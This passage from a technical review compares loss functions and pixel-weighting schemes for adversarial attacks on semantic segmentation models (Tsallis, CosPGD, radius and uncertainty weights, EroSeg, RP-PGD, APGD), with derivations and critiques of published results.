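Croce and colleagues arrive at the same gradient. (One intermediate line of their proof has a derivative inside the logarithm where it should be outside, but the last line is right.)

The weight can be written as $\tfrac12[\,p_y\log(1+p_y) - p_y\log p_y\,]$. Both terms go to 0 with $p_y$, so the weight vanishes for confidently wrong pixels. Because of the logarithm in the second term, it falls more slowly than $p_y$ does. When $p_y$ drops from 10% to 1%, the weight shrinks by a factor of about five.

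The vanishing gradient is less desirable in a targeted attack. The "sky" and "grass" attacks of Croce and colleagues minimise the divergence between the prediction and the target label. Each pixel's weight then depends on the target class's probability, so a pixel with a very low predicted probability of sky contributes almost nothing until that probability rises.

### Tsallis cross-entropy

Matyasko and colleagues build their attack, TsallisPGD, on a loss with an adjustable parameter $q$:

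$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad q \neq 1$$

The loss is named after Constantino Tsallis, a physicist who generalised entropy in a similar way. For small $s$, $p^s$ is close to $1 + s \log p$, so as $q$ approaches 1 the loss approaches $-\log p_y$, which is ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 0$ it is $1 - p_y$, the bounded loss that gives a lower bound on the number of wrong pixels.

The derivative of $L_q$ with respect to $p_y$ is $-p_y^{-q}$. Multiplying it by $-p_y$ gives the weight

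$$w_q(p_y) = p_y^{\,1-q}$$

For $q$ below 1, the weight rises with $p_y$, and the smaller $q$ is, the more sharply it favours confident pixels. But a confidently correct pixel has a short cross-entropy gradient to begin with, so the greatest pull comes somewhere in between. Matyasko and colleagues locate it with the lower bound on the squared length of the cross-entropy gradient. Multiplying that bound by the squared weight gives

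$$\|\nabla_u L_q\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{K}{K-1}\, p_y^{\,2(1-q)}(1-p_y)^2$$

The right-hand side is largest where its logarithm has derivative zero, which means $(1-q)/p_y = 1/(1-p_y)$. Solving for $p_y$ gives

$$p^* = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The peak is at 0.75 for $q = -2$, 0.5 for $q = 0$ and 0.33 for $q = 0.5$, and it moves to 0 as $q$ approaches 1.

With two classes the bound is an equality, so $p^*$ is the exact peak. With more classes, $p^*$ is the peak of the bound but not necessarily of the gradient length, which also depends on how the wrong classes share their probability. For 21 classes, the gradient lengths of two pixels with the same $p_y$ can differ by a factor of up to 1.38, so at $q = 0$ the pixel with the longest gradient may have any $p_y$ from about 0.24 to 0.76. The formula is a useful guide to what changing $q$ does, but an attacker can't use it to target pixels of one exact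 confidence.

### The cosine in CosPGD

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *CosPGD*, multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine of the angle between the predicted distribution and the label distribution:

$$\cos(p, e_y) = \frac{p \cdot e_y}{\|p\|_2\,\|e_y\|_2} = \frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}$$

The factor is 1 when the model is certain of the right class and approaches 0 as $p_y$ approaches 0. An attacker can compute such an alignment score for any per-pixel prediction and its target, so Agnihotri and colleagues also attack models that estimate each pixel's motion between video frames or restore damaged images. SegPGD's sorting has no natural equivalent for these models because they output numbers rather than labels.

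Suppose first that the attacker treats the cosine as a constant when computing the gradient, so that it acts purely as a pixel weight. With two classes, the weights are then as follows:

| $p_y$ | Cross-entropy | Cosine | Jensen–Shannon | Tsallis, $q=0$ | Tsallis, $q=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.336 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
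| 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

Only the ratios within each column matter. The Jensen–Shannon weight is about 15 times as large at 0.9 as at 0.01, the cosine weight nearly 100 times as large, and the Tsallis weight with $q=-2$ more than 700,000 times as large.

In the earlier example image, a tenth of the pixels are wrong with $p_y = 0.05$ and the rest are right with $p_y = 0.95$. Under cross-entropy, the wrong pixels supply 68% of the total pull. With two classes, the Jensen–Shannon loss reduces their share to 32%. The cosine and $q = 0$ both reduce it to 10%, their share of the image, because they give pixels at 0.05 and 0.95 equal weight. At $q = -2$ the share is 0.03%, which nearly masks out the wrong pixels.

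With more than two classes, the cosine also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Take two pixels with $p_y = 0.2$ in a 21-class model. If one other class has the remaining 0.8, the predicted label is wrong and the cosine is 0.24. If the other 20 classes have 0.04 each, the predicted label is right and the cosine is 0.75. Jensen–Shannon and Tsallis give both pixels the same weight, since they depend only on $p_y$.

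### Does the gradient pass through the cosine?

The equations in *CosPGD* include the cosine in the expression whose gradient the attacker takes, so as written the attacker differentiates the cosine along with the cross-entropy. Agnihotri and colleagues also describe the scaling as "smooth and fully differentiable", which suggests the same reading. The documentation of the *CosPGD* software package lists a function that scales the pixel losses but does not specify whether gradients flow through the scaling factor.

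The choice matters a great deal. With two classes, differentiating the product gives the effective weight

$$\frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}\left(1 + \frac{(1-p_y)\log p_y}{\|p\|_2^2}\right)$$

This is 0.98 at $p_y = 0.9$ and 0.22 at 0.5, but $-0.17$ at 0.1 and $-0.04$ at 0.01. It is negative below $p_y \approx 0.415$, where the attack pushes a wrong pixel back toward its correct class. With two classes this might be tolerable, because a pixel at 0.415 is still wrong.

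The problem is worse with 21 classes. For a given $p_y$, the product is largest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, because this minimises $\|p\|_2$. The overall maximum is near $p_y = 0.19$, with each of the other classes at about 4%. The correct class is still the most probable there, so an attacker who maximised this loss at every pixel would mislabel none of them.

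Holding the cosine constant avoids this, but with three or more classes the weight depends on more than $p_y$, so the weighted cross-entropy gradient is not the gradient of any function. The attacker then has a direction for each step but no matching loss value for measuring progress. The product of the cosine and the cross-entropy is a poor substitute because it can be higher for a confidently correct pixel than for a misclassified one. In the two-class case, it is 0.10 for a pixel at $p_y = 0.9$ and 0.05 for a pixel at $p_y = 0.01$.

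Agnihotri and colleagues support CosPGD partly by showing how its image gradients change between steps. On a DeepLabV3 model for Pascal VOC, they changed direction less often than those of PGD and SegPGD, and the size of the changes stayed stable. Stable gradients help a search that is going the right way, but they are weak evidence that it is. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient of plain cross-entropy never changes direction, yet the attack mislabels only one pixel when it could have mislabeled both.

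### The small examples again

The two-pixel and three-pixel images from the previous section show what each weight can and cannot repair. Ten sign steps of 0.2 from $\delta = 0$ end as follows, with two wrong pixels again the maximum in both images:

| Attack loss | Two pixels: final $\delta$, wrong pixels | Three pixels: final $\delta$, wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, held constant | $-0.8$, two wrong | 0.4, one wrong |
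| Jensen–Shannon | 0.4, one wrong | 0.8, one wrong |
| Tsallis, $q = 0$ | $-0.8$, two wrong | 0.4, one wrong |
| Tsallis, $q = -2$ | $-1.0$, two wrong | 0, none wrong |

In the two-pixel image, the Jensen–Shannon loss still gives the pixel that was wrong from the start just enough weight to determine the direction of the first step. The Tsallis loss with $q=-2$ has the opposite problem in the three-pixel image. Pixel A reacts most strongly to $\delta$, but its weight collapses as soon as it becomes wrong, so the attack oscillates as it did with the mask. Even a smooth weight can cause oscillation if it falls steeply enough.

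None of the losses produces two wrong pixels in the three-pixel image, because the slope at $\delta = 0$ points towards flipping A for every weight in the table.

### No single $q$ is best

Matyasko and colleagues tested six fixed values of $q$ on three adversarially trained models, one per dataset. They again ran 300 steps of APGD from one random start. The table shows the percentage of pixels that stayed correct. For the "combined" column, they ran several values of $q$ and kept the strongest result for each image.

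| Model and budget | $q=-3$ | $q=-2$ | $q=-1$ | $q=0$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=1$ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, 0.25/255 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 61.9 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, 0.5/255 | 28.6 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 28.9 | 31.2 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, 1/255 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 4/255 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
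| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 8/255 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 12/255 | 32.3 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 4/255 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 57.4 | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 8/255 | 40.3 | 38.5 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 32.9 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 12/255 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 |

Cross-entropy ($q = 1$) is never the best choice. On Pascal VOC at 12/255, it leaves 52.4% of pixels correct, while $q = -1$ leaves 31.5%. Moving to $q = 0.5$ gives about two thirds of that improvement, so replacing cross-entropy matters more here than fine-tuning $q$ afterwards. But $q$ can be too low. At 4/255 on both Pascal VOC and ADE20K, cross-entropy beats all three negative values.

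On Pascal VOC and ADE20K, the best value moves from 0.5 to 0 to $-1$ as the budget grows. This fits the conjecture of Croce and colleagues that wrong pixels should get less weight at larger budgets. The Cityscapes model does not fit it, with a best value of $-2$ at the smallest budget and $-1$ at the other two. That model, a PSPNet, was trained with DDC-AT, as was the Pascal VOC model that departed from the conjecture in the comparison of the mask with the Jensen–Shannon loss.

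Combining several values of $q$ lowers accuracy further in every row, for example from 31.5% to 27.2% on Pascal VOC at 12/255. Matyasko and colleagues take this as a sign that different values expose different sets of vulnerable pixels. The result is more direct evidence that the best $q$ varies from image to image, because the combination keeps only the best run's perturbation for each image. It also takes several times as much computation as one run. Picking the best of several random starts with the same $q$ for each image would also lower accuracy somewhat, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

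### Do similar weights give similar attacks?

If the pixel weight accounts for most of a loss's strength, two losses with similar weights should leave similar numbers of pixels correct. With two classes, the Jensen–Shannon loss's gradient with respect to the logits is largest at $p_y \approx 0.32$, very near the Tsallis loss's peak at 0.33 for $q = 0.5$. The cosine-weighted loss's gradient, with the cosine held constant, peaks at 0.5, as does the Tsallis loss's for $q = 0$.

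The results of Matyasko and colleagues on the Pascal VOC model bear this out surprisingly well. The pairs below come from two separate experiments with the same type of search:

| Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 |
| Tsallis, $q = 0.5$ | 88.8 | 73.9 | 38.5 |
| CosPGD | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Tsallis, $q = 0$ | 88.9 | 73.1 | 34.2 |

On the ADE20K Segmenter, the members of each pair differ by less than one point at every budget. On the Cityscapes PSPNet, they differ by up to two points, but this comparison is less precise because even plain cross-entropy differs by up to 1.6 points between the two experiments.

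The match between CosPGD and $q = 0$ suggests that Matyasko and colleagues held the cosine constant when differentiating the loss. Differentiating the cosine too would make the weight of many wrong pixels negative, so nearly the same accuracy at all three budgets would be an odd coincidence. This evidence is only indirect, because attacks that work differently can reach the same final accuracy.

CosPGD looked far weaker when Croce and colleagues tested it. On their adversarially trained UPerNet for ADE20K, with a perturbation bound of 12/255, it left 19.5% of pixels correct, while the version Matyasko and colleagues ran on the same model left 3.9%. Croce and colleagues used PGD with a fixed step size and Matyasko and colleagues used APGD, which accounts for some of the gap. But the same change hardly affected SegPGD, which left 5.5% of pixels correct in one study and 5.3% in the other. Either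 CosPGD depends unusually heavily on the search method, or the two teams implemented different losses.

There is some reason to suspect the loss. Croce and colleagues wrote their own implementation after corresponding with the attack's inventors, and their formula applies a sigmoid to each logit where the original applies softmax to all of them together. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, maps each logit separately to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel's true class has a logit of 5 and the only other class has 10. Softmax gives the true class a probability of 0.7% and a cosine of 0.007, so the misclassified pixel gets almost no weight. With the sigmoid, both numbers are close to 1 and the cosine is 0.70. Subtracting 10 from both logits leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but reduces the sigmoid version's cosine to 0.013. The sigmoid weight therefore depends on an arbitrary offset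 in the logits, and it may not reduce the influence of misclassified pixels at all.

For each image, they also kept the perturbation with the highest loss. If that was CosPGD's own loss, the rule could have discarded the better perturbations, because the product of cosine and cross-entropy falls again once a pixel is confidently wrong. Published accuracies alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so CosPGD's poor result in that comparison is not good evidence against weighting pixels by the cosine.

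### Sweeping $q$ during the attack

An attacker does not know the best $q$ in advance, and running every value is expensive. Matyasko and colleagues instead change $q$ during a single run. They considered six linear schedules, which start at $-3$, $-2$ or $-1$ and end at 0.5 or 1. To choose among them, they did the following:

1. Set aside validation images that play no part in the final test.
2. Attack those images with each of the six schedules.
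3. Rank the schedules separately for each combination of model and budget.
4. Average each schedule's ranks, and keep the one with the best average.

The sweep from $-2$ to 1 won and was then used unchanged for every model and budget in the final comparison, where it had the best average rank of the six attacks tested. Ranking prevents one model with large differences from deciding the outcome alone, but it also discards the size of the differences, so a schedule can rank best overall by winning narrowly in many settings while losing badly in a few.

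As $q$ changes steadily, the attack's focus shifts slowly at first and faster towards the end. The peak of the proxy starts at $p_y = 0.75$ and is still at 0.6 halfway through the run. It reaches 0.5 after two thirds of the steps and 0.33 after five sixths, then falls to 0 in the last sixth. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels that are correct or near the boundary for most of the run, and resembles cross-entropy only in a short final phase.

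On the three models from the fixed-$q$ experiment, the sweep left 62.9%, 27.3% and 4.1% of pixels correct on Cityscapes, 88.7%, 72.8% and 30.7% on Pascal VOC, and 55.4%, 34.0% and 9.1% on ADE20K, in order of increasing budget. It matched or slightly beat the best fixed $q$ in all nine cases, without requiring $q$ to be chosen for each model, but the two experiments differ slightly, which makes most of these leads too narrow to trust. The sweep fell short of the combined result in all nine cases, by 3.5 percentage points on Pascal VOC at 12/255.

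Because the sweep ends with cross-entropy, its last steps can again favor pixels that are already wrong. In the two-pixel image, ten sign steps with the sweep reach $\delta = -1$ at the fifth step, where both pixels are wrong. The later steps raise the loss on the pixel that was wrong from the start and return $\delta$ to 0, where only that pixel is wrong. An attacker should therefore keep the perturbation from the step with the most wrong pixels, as with SegPGD.

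The changing loss also makes it harder to measure the attack's progress. For a pixel that stays at $p_y = 0.5$, $L_q$ rises from 0.29 at $q=-2$ to 0.69 at $q = 1$ even though the perturbation has not changed. APGD could treat this increase as progress, so, as with the mask, it needs a fixed measure such as ordinary cross-entropy.

Matyasko and colleagues suggest that future work could choose $q$ automatically at each step. Their experiments do not show whether the direction of the sweep matters. All six candidates start with a negative $q$, which focuses the first steps mainly on confidently correct pixels, and none starts near the decision boundary and works outwards.

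## Should the attack start with the pixels that are easiest to flip?

Qu and colleagues recommend the opposite order to the sweep of $q$. They argue that a limited perturbation budget should go to vulnerable pixels, because resistant pixels use up perturbation that could have flipped weaker ones. They find the vulnerable pixels using the certified radius, a tool from work on defenses. It is a perturbation size below which a prediction provably stays the same.

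### A radius for every pixel

The radius comes from randomised smoothing, a technique that averages a model's output over random noise. Draw a normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every colour value, add the numbers to the image, and run the model $F$. The smoothed model $G$ returns the average output over all such draws:

$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[F(x+\beta)\big]$$

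Averaging makes the output change slowly. Let $p_A$ be the smoothed model's highest class probability at a pixel, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A perturbation $\delta$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. The pixel keeps its label while $p_A$ stays above one half, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is zero, so the certified radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

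With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. No perturbation of the whole image with an $l_2$ length below 0.32 can change this pixel's smoothed label. On a crop of 473 by 473 pixels, that length is equivalent to changing every colour value by a tenth of a level, or a single value by 82 levels.

Averaging over every possible noise draw is impossible, so Qu and colleagues average over eight noisy copies of the image. The attacker only needs to rank the pixels, so it doesn't need the statistical lower bound on $p_A$ that a defender would.

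### From radii to weights

The attack multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,a r + b}}, \qquad a = 2,\; b = -4$$

so a larger radius means a smaller weight. It otherwise runs ordinary PGD, with 50 steps for $l_1$ and $l_2$ budgets and 20 for $l_\infty$, and recomputes the radii every eight steps.

Processing the noisy copies adds seven rounds of eight forward passes to a 50-step attack. Qu and colleagues measured an 11% increase in running time, from 3.6 to 4.0 seconds per image. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, the 56 extra passes should add about 37%, unless the noisy copies run in parallel. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, ran the published code and found it took 1.4 times as long.

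The experiments cannot have used the formula exactly as printed. The default $\sigma$ is 0.001, so even a pixel with $p_A = 0.999999$ has a radius below 0.005. All confidently labelled pixels then have weights of about 0.98, and the attack is almost identical to PGD. Yet accuracy on Pascal VOC ranges from 28.3% to 38.1% depending on $a$ and $b$. The code probably measures the radius in other units, perhaps in multiples of $\sigma$. If so, the weight falls from 0.98 at $p_A = 0.5$ to 0.81 at 0.9 and 0.10 at 0.999, and the attack would differ substantially from PGD.

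### A gain over which attack?

Qu and colleagues advertise a relative gain of 50% over PGD in reducing pixel accuracy, but the average over all settings is 13.9%. The advertised figure matches one result, 53.8% for PSANet on Cityscapes with an $l_1$ budget of 500. Their examples for the other norms are 9.4% for HRNet on Pascal VOC with an $l_2$ budget of 1.5, and 12.7% for PSPNet on ADE20K with an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.004.

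They do not define "relative gain", and the choice matters. These are the pixel accuracies at the default $l_2$ budget of 1.5, with two ways of expressing the difference:

| Dataset and model | PGD | Radius weights | Fewer correct pixels | More wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet | 39.7% | 30.9% | 22% | 15% |
| Cityscapes, HRNet | 58.1% | 50.7% | 13% | 18% |
| ADE20K, PSANet | 18.2% | 14.6% | 20% | 4% |

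The gain also depends on $a$ and $b$. On ADE20K, two of the nine tested combinations, both with $a = 1$, left more pixels correctly labeled than plain PGD did.

The baselines are weak: the fast gradient sign method, Dense Adversary Generation, and PGD with cross-entropy. The comparison omits masked cross-entropy and SegPGD, which was published the year before. The paper's printed version of Dense Adversary Generation has no active set, so it doesn't test the effect of dropping pixels that are already misclassified either. Many different reweightings beat plain cross-entropy, so beating it is little evidence for weighting by the radius in particular.

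### Does the radius find the easy pixels?

The radius describes the smoothed model, but the attacker wants to fool the original one. Qu and colleagues reply that the two models are close when $\sigma$ is small, so the ranking should carry over. But as $\sigma$ shrinks, $p_A$ approaches the original model's highest probability, and ranking pixels by radius becomes ranking them by confidence. A $\sigma$ of 0.001 is a quarter of a colour level, and segmentation models barely react to random noise of that size. The attacker could then get the ranking from the forward pass that PGD already makes. The number of noisy copies hardly affects the results, which fits this explanation.

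Some evidence suggests that the quality of the ranking matters. Qu and colleagues also computed radii with CLEVER, an older method that estimates how quickly a model's output can change. With very few samples, the radii were inaccurate, and the attack on Pascal VOC left 41.6% of pixels correct, slightly worse than PGD's 39.7%. With more samples, it left 35.4%, but computing the radii took about a hundred times as long as with smoothing.

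Confidence is still an imperfect guide to how easily a pixel flips. Maag and Fischer point out that in a linear model, the distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the length of its gradient. A pixel with a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 needs a perturbation of length 2, while one with a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 6 needs only 0.5, even though the model is more confident about the second pixel.

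The ranking can also change with the norm. Qu and colleagues assume that a pixel with a larger $l_2$ radius also has larger $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ radii, but the inequalities between norms do not imply this. For example, suppose two pixels have margins of $1 - \delta_1$ and $1.5 - 0.5(\delta_2 + \delta_3 + \delta_4 + \delta_5)$. Their boundaries lie at $l_2$ distances of 1 and 1.5, but at $l_\infty$ distances of 1 and 0.75, so the ranking reverses.

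Sharing out a budget makes more sense under $l_1$ and $l_2$, which limit the total change to the image. An $l_\infty$ budget limits the change to each colour value separately, so targeting a hard pixel hinders the attack on other pixels only if flipping it requires moving a colour value in the opposite direction from the one they need.

### Uncertain is not the same as correct

Qu and colleagues define the radius for the true label but compute it from the class with the highest probability. A pixel that the model misclassifies with high confidence therefore has a large computed radius and a small weight. Some of the improvement over PGD may come from giving these pixels less weight, as the losses in the previous sections do, rather than from attacking vulnerable pixels first.

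With two classes, radius weighting gives the same weight to a pixel classified correctly with 95% confidence and one classified wrongly with 95% confidence. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the image's pixels are wrong, those pixels therefore still contribute 68% of the gradient, the same share as with plain cross-entropy.

Maag and Fischer weight pixels more directly, by the model's uncertainty. They multiply each pixel's loss by $e^{U}$ and tried four choices of $U$, three based on gaps between class probabilities and one on the entropy

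$$E = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

which is 0 for a certain prediction and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The weight $e^E$ thus runs from 1 to $K$. The four choices performed almost equally. Entropy was slightly ahead for iterated sign steps, and the gap between the two most likely classes did worst overall, although it is the closest of the four to a distance from the boundary.

Their other scheme sets a pixel's loss to zero once the model gives it a wrong label with a probability of at least 75%. Pixels mislabeled with a lower probability stay in the loss to keep them from flipping back to the correct label.

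The table gives the length of a pixel's gradient at the logits in the two-class case, up to a constant factor, with the weights held constant. The radius is in multiples of $\sigma$. The last column is the starting set of EroSeg, an attack described below.

| $p_y$ | Cross-entropy | Radius weight | Entropy weight | 75% mask | EroSeg, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
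| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy already favours uncertain pixels among those that are still classified correctly, so there is less reason to favour them further. Weighting pixels by radius or entropy also leaves much of the gradient coming from pixels that are already misclassified.

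The experimental results match the table. On Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, the 75% mask generally did better than entropy weights, and combining the two was no better than using the mask alone. With PGD, the uncertainty-based losses raised the share of mislabeled pixels by up to 62.5 percentage points.

Maag and Fischer also replaced the radius weights in Qu and colleagues' code with their mask and attacked PSPNet on Pascal VOC. The share of wrong pixels rose from 59.9% to 86.5% with an $l_2$ budget of 1, and from 82.5% to 99.7% with an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.004. This is strong evidence that dropping confidently wrong pixels helps more than weighting by radius. It does not show whether easy or hard pixels should come first among the correct ones, because the mask does not change how cross-entropy weights those pixels.

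### When easy pixels need help

An easy pixel may flip without extra weight because the perturbation that flips a harder pixel also flips it. Extra weight on the easy pixel helps when the two pixels require conflicting perturbations and the hard one can't be flipped within the bound.

Suppose an image has two classes and one adjustable colour value $\delta$. Forty pixels of a large, uniform area have the margin $5 - 4\delta$, and two pixels at the edge of an object have $0.5 + \delta$. The forty flip when $\delta$ exceeds 1.25, and the two flip when it drops below $-0.5$. From $\delta = 0$, small steps lead to these numbers of wrong pixels:

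| Attack | Budget 1 | Budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 40 |
| Radius weights | 2 | 2 |
| Best possible | 2 | 40 |

At the start, the forty confident pixels together pull $\delta$ upwards with a strength of 1.07, and the two uncertain ones pull it down with 0.76. Radius weights change these strengths to 0.30 and 0.73, so $\delta$ moves down instead, which is right at the smaller budget but a serious mistake at the larger one.

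The fixed-$q$ results fit this pattern on Pascal VOC and ADE20K but not on Cityscapes. They are only a partial test, because a lower $q$ also reduces the weight of misclassified pixels.

### Spreading outwards from uncertain pixels

The attack EroSeg, from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, starts with easy pixels and moves on to harder ones. Its loss first includes only correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8. At step $t$ the threshold rises to

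$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

The argument for starting with the easiest pixels is that segmentation models use context to correct local errors, so flipping the uncertain pixels should weaken the contextual evidence for the labels of their confidently classified neighbours.

The motivating experiment attacked different groups of correctly classified pixels separately. Attacking only those with a confidence of 1 had minimal effect. This may mean that such pixels are very hard to flip, but the experiment's design could also explain the result. If the attack reselects the group at every step, a pixel drops out as soon as its confidence falls below 1, long before it flips. It is unclear from the description whether the group was fixed.

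EroSeg brought mIoU on Pascal VOC below 3% in ten steps at a budget of 8/255, and outperformed PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and a region-based attack from 3 to 50 steps. The order in which it attacks pixels is only one possible reason. Its threshold reaches 0.91 at the first step, 0.96 at the second and 0.98 at the third, so EroSeg soon becomes almost an ordinary mask on wrong pixels. It also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3, which suits mIoU, an average over 20 object classes and one background class. The tests covered starting thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 but not 1, which would have removed the easy-first phase and kept everything else.

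### Weight on the pixels that resist

*TranSegPGD* (Jia, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives high weights to the pixels that the model still labels correctly, as in SegPGD. It calls these pixels "hard-to-attack", which suggests that it prioritizes the hardest pixels, but it counts a borderline correct pixel as just as hard as a very confident one.

A second stage is meant to produce perturbations that also fool other models. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each pixel's predicted distribution has moved from its prediction on the clean image, and favours pixels with above-average divergence. Many of these pixels will already be misclassified, so this stage can undo the first stage's emphasis.

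Each stage alone nevertheless beat plain PGD, and the two together did best. On the PSPNet used to compute the perturbations, mIoU fell to 4.6% with PGD, 2.8% with the first stage, 3.9% with the second, and 1.6% with both. On a deeper PSPNet that the attacker could not access, the figures were 36.9%, 36.4%, 36.2% and 34.6%, in the same order.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *RP-PGD*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, use each pixel's history instead of its current confidence. They divide the pixels into three regions: those that have been correct at every step so far, those that started correct but have flipped at least once, and those that were wrong on the clean image. At step $i$ of $N$, the cross-entropy weights are

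$$\lambda_{\text{never flipped}} = \frac{2N-i}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{flipped}} = \frac{i-1}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{wrong at start}} = \frac{1}{2N}$$

In a 100-step attack, the weight on pixels that have never flipped falls from 0.995 to 0.5, while the weight on flipped pixels rises from 0 to 0.495. Pixels that were wrong at the start keep a weight of 0.005.

To justify that tiny weight, Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the initially wrong pixels became correct during 100 steps of PGD. The test used ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps pushing on those pixels, so it cannot show that they stay wrong when the attack ignores them. A better argument comes from removing them from the loss altogether, which made little difference:

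| Pixels in the loss | mIoU, standard PSPNet | mIoU, adversarially trained PSPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Never flipped | 2.65% | 13.37% |
| Never flipped, flipped | 0.65% | 10.06% |
| Never flipped, wrong at start | 2.97% | 12.84% |
| All three regions | 0.61% | 9.83% |

Most of the gain comes from continuing to target pixels after they flip. However, the attack in the top row permanently stops targeting a pixel after its first flip, even if the pixel becomes correct again. Masked cross-entropy would target that pixel again, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage over an ordinary mask.

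Putting too much weight on protecting flipped pixels weakens the attack. With fixed weights of 0.2 on never-flipped pixels, 0.6 on flipped ones and 0.2 on the rest, mIoU on the standard model was 6.84%. Moving the 0.6 to the never-flipped pixels lowered it to 1.17%. Late in an attack, the pixels that have never flipped are mostly those that are hard to flip, so this result favours focusing on hard pixels.

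The full attack adds a term that makes the model's average internal features for different classes more alike. The term lowered mIoU further, to 0.48% and 7.69%.

### What a fair test would need

None of these experiments compares an easy-first attack with a hard-first one while keeping everything else the same. Matyasko and colleagues used the same search for all their losses, but their baselines include no attack that favours vulnerable pixels. Maag and Fischer also kept the search fixed when they swapped the weights, but the swap changed how misclassified pixels were treated. EroSeg's comparison varies the object weights along with the order of attack.

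A clean test could give wrong pixels the same treatment in every run, for example by masking them when computing the gradient, and weight the cross-entropy of each correct pixel by

$$w = (1-p_y)^{s}$$

Before weighting, the gradient at the logits is roughly proportional to $1-p_y$, so $s = 1$ would strengthen the preference for uncertain pixels and $s = 0$ would leave the ordinary mask. At $s = -1$, all correct pixels would contribute about equally to the gradient. Lower values would favour confident pixels, with a cap to keep the weights from growing without limit. Running the attack with $s$ going from 1 down to $-2$, and then again from $-2$ up to 1, would test the effect of the order separately from that of the average emphasis.

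All runs would need the same step-size rule, starting points and computing time, including the time spent on noisy copies. The comparison should cover several budgets, since the best order may reverse as the budget grows, and should include the number of wrong pixels as well as mIoU. Recording when each pixel flips would also test EroSeg's central assumption that confident pixels become easier to flip once their uncertain neighbours have flipped.

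## How much depends on the search rather than on the loss?

Published comparisons of attacks often change the search as well as the loss, so the loss may not be the reason one attack outperforms another. The search includes the step size, the starting point, the number of steps and the rule for choosing which perturbation to keep. For one adversarially trained model, the two effects can be roughly separated using two published tables. A better search lowered the model's accuracy under SegPGD by about 9 points, while replacing cross-entropy with its masked version under the same search lowered accuracy by about 22 points.

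### How APGD sets its step size

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists three weaknesses of ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, it doesn't adjust to the number of steps left, and it doesn't adjust when the loss stops rising. With the paper's replacement, APGD, the attacker chooses only the number of steps.

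1. Take a sign step of size $\eta$ from the current image $x^{(k)}$ and project back to the budget. Call the result $z$. At the start, $\eta = 2\varepsilon$.
2. Go three quarters of the way to $z$, add a quarter of the previous move, and project again:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

3. Remember the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve $\eta$ if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and $\eta$ stayed the same there.
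5. After halving, continue from the image with the highest loss.

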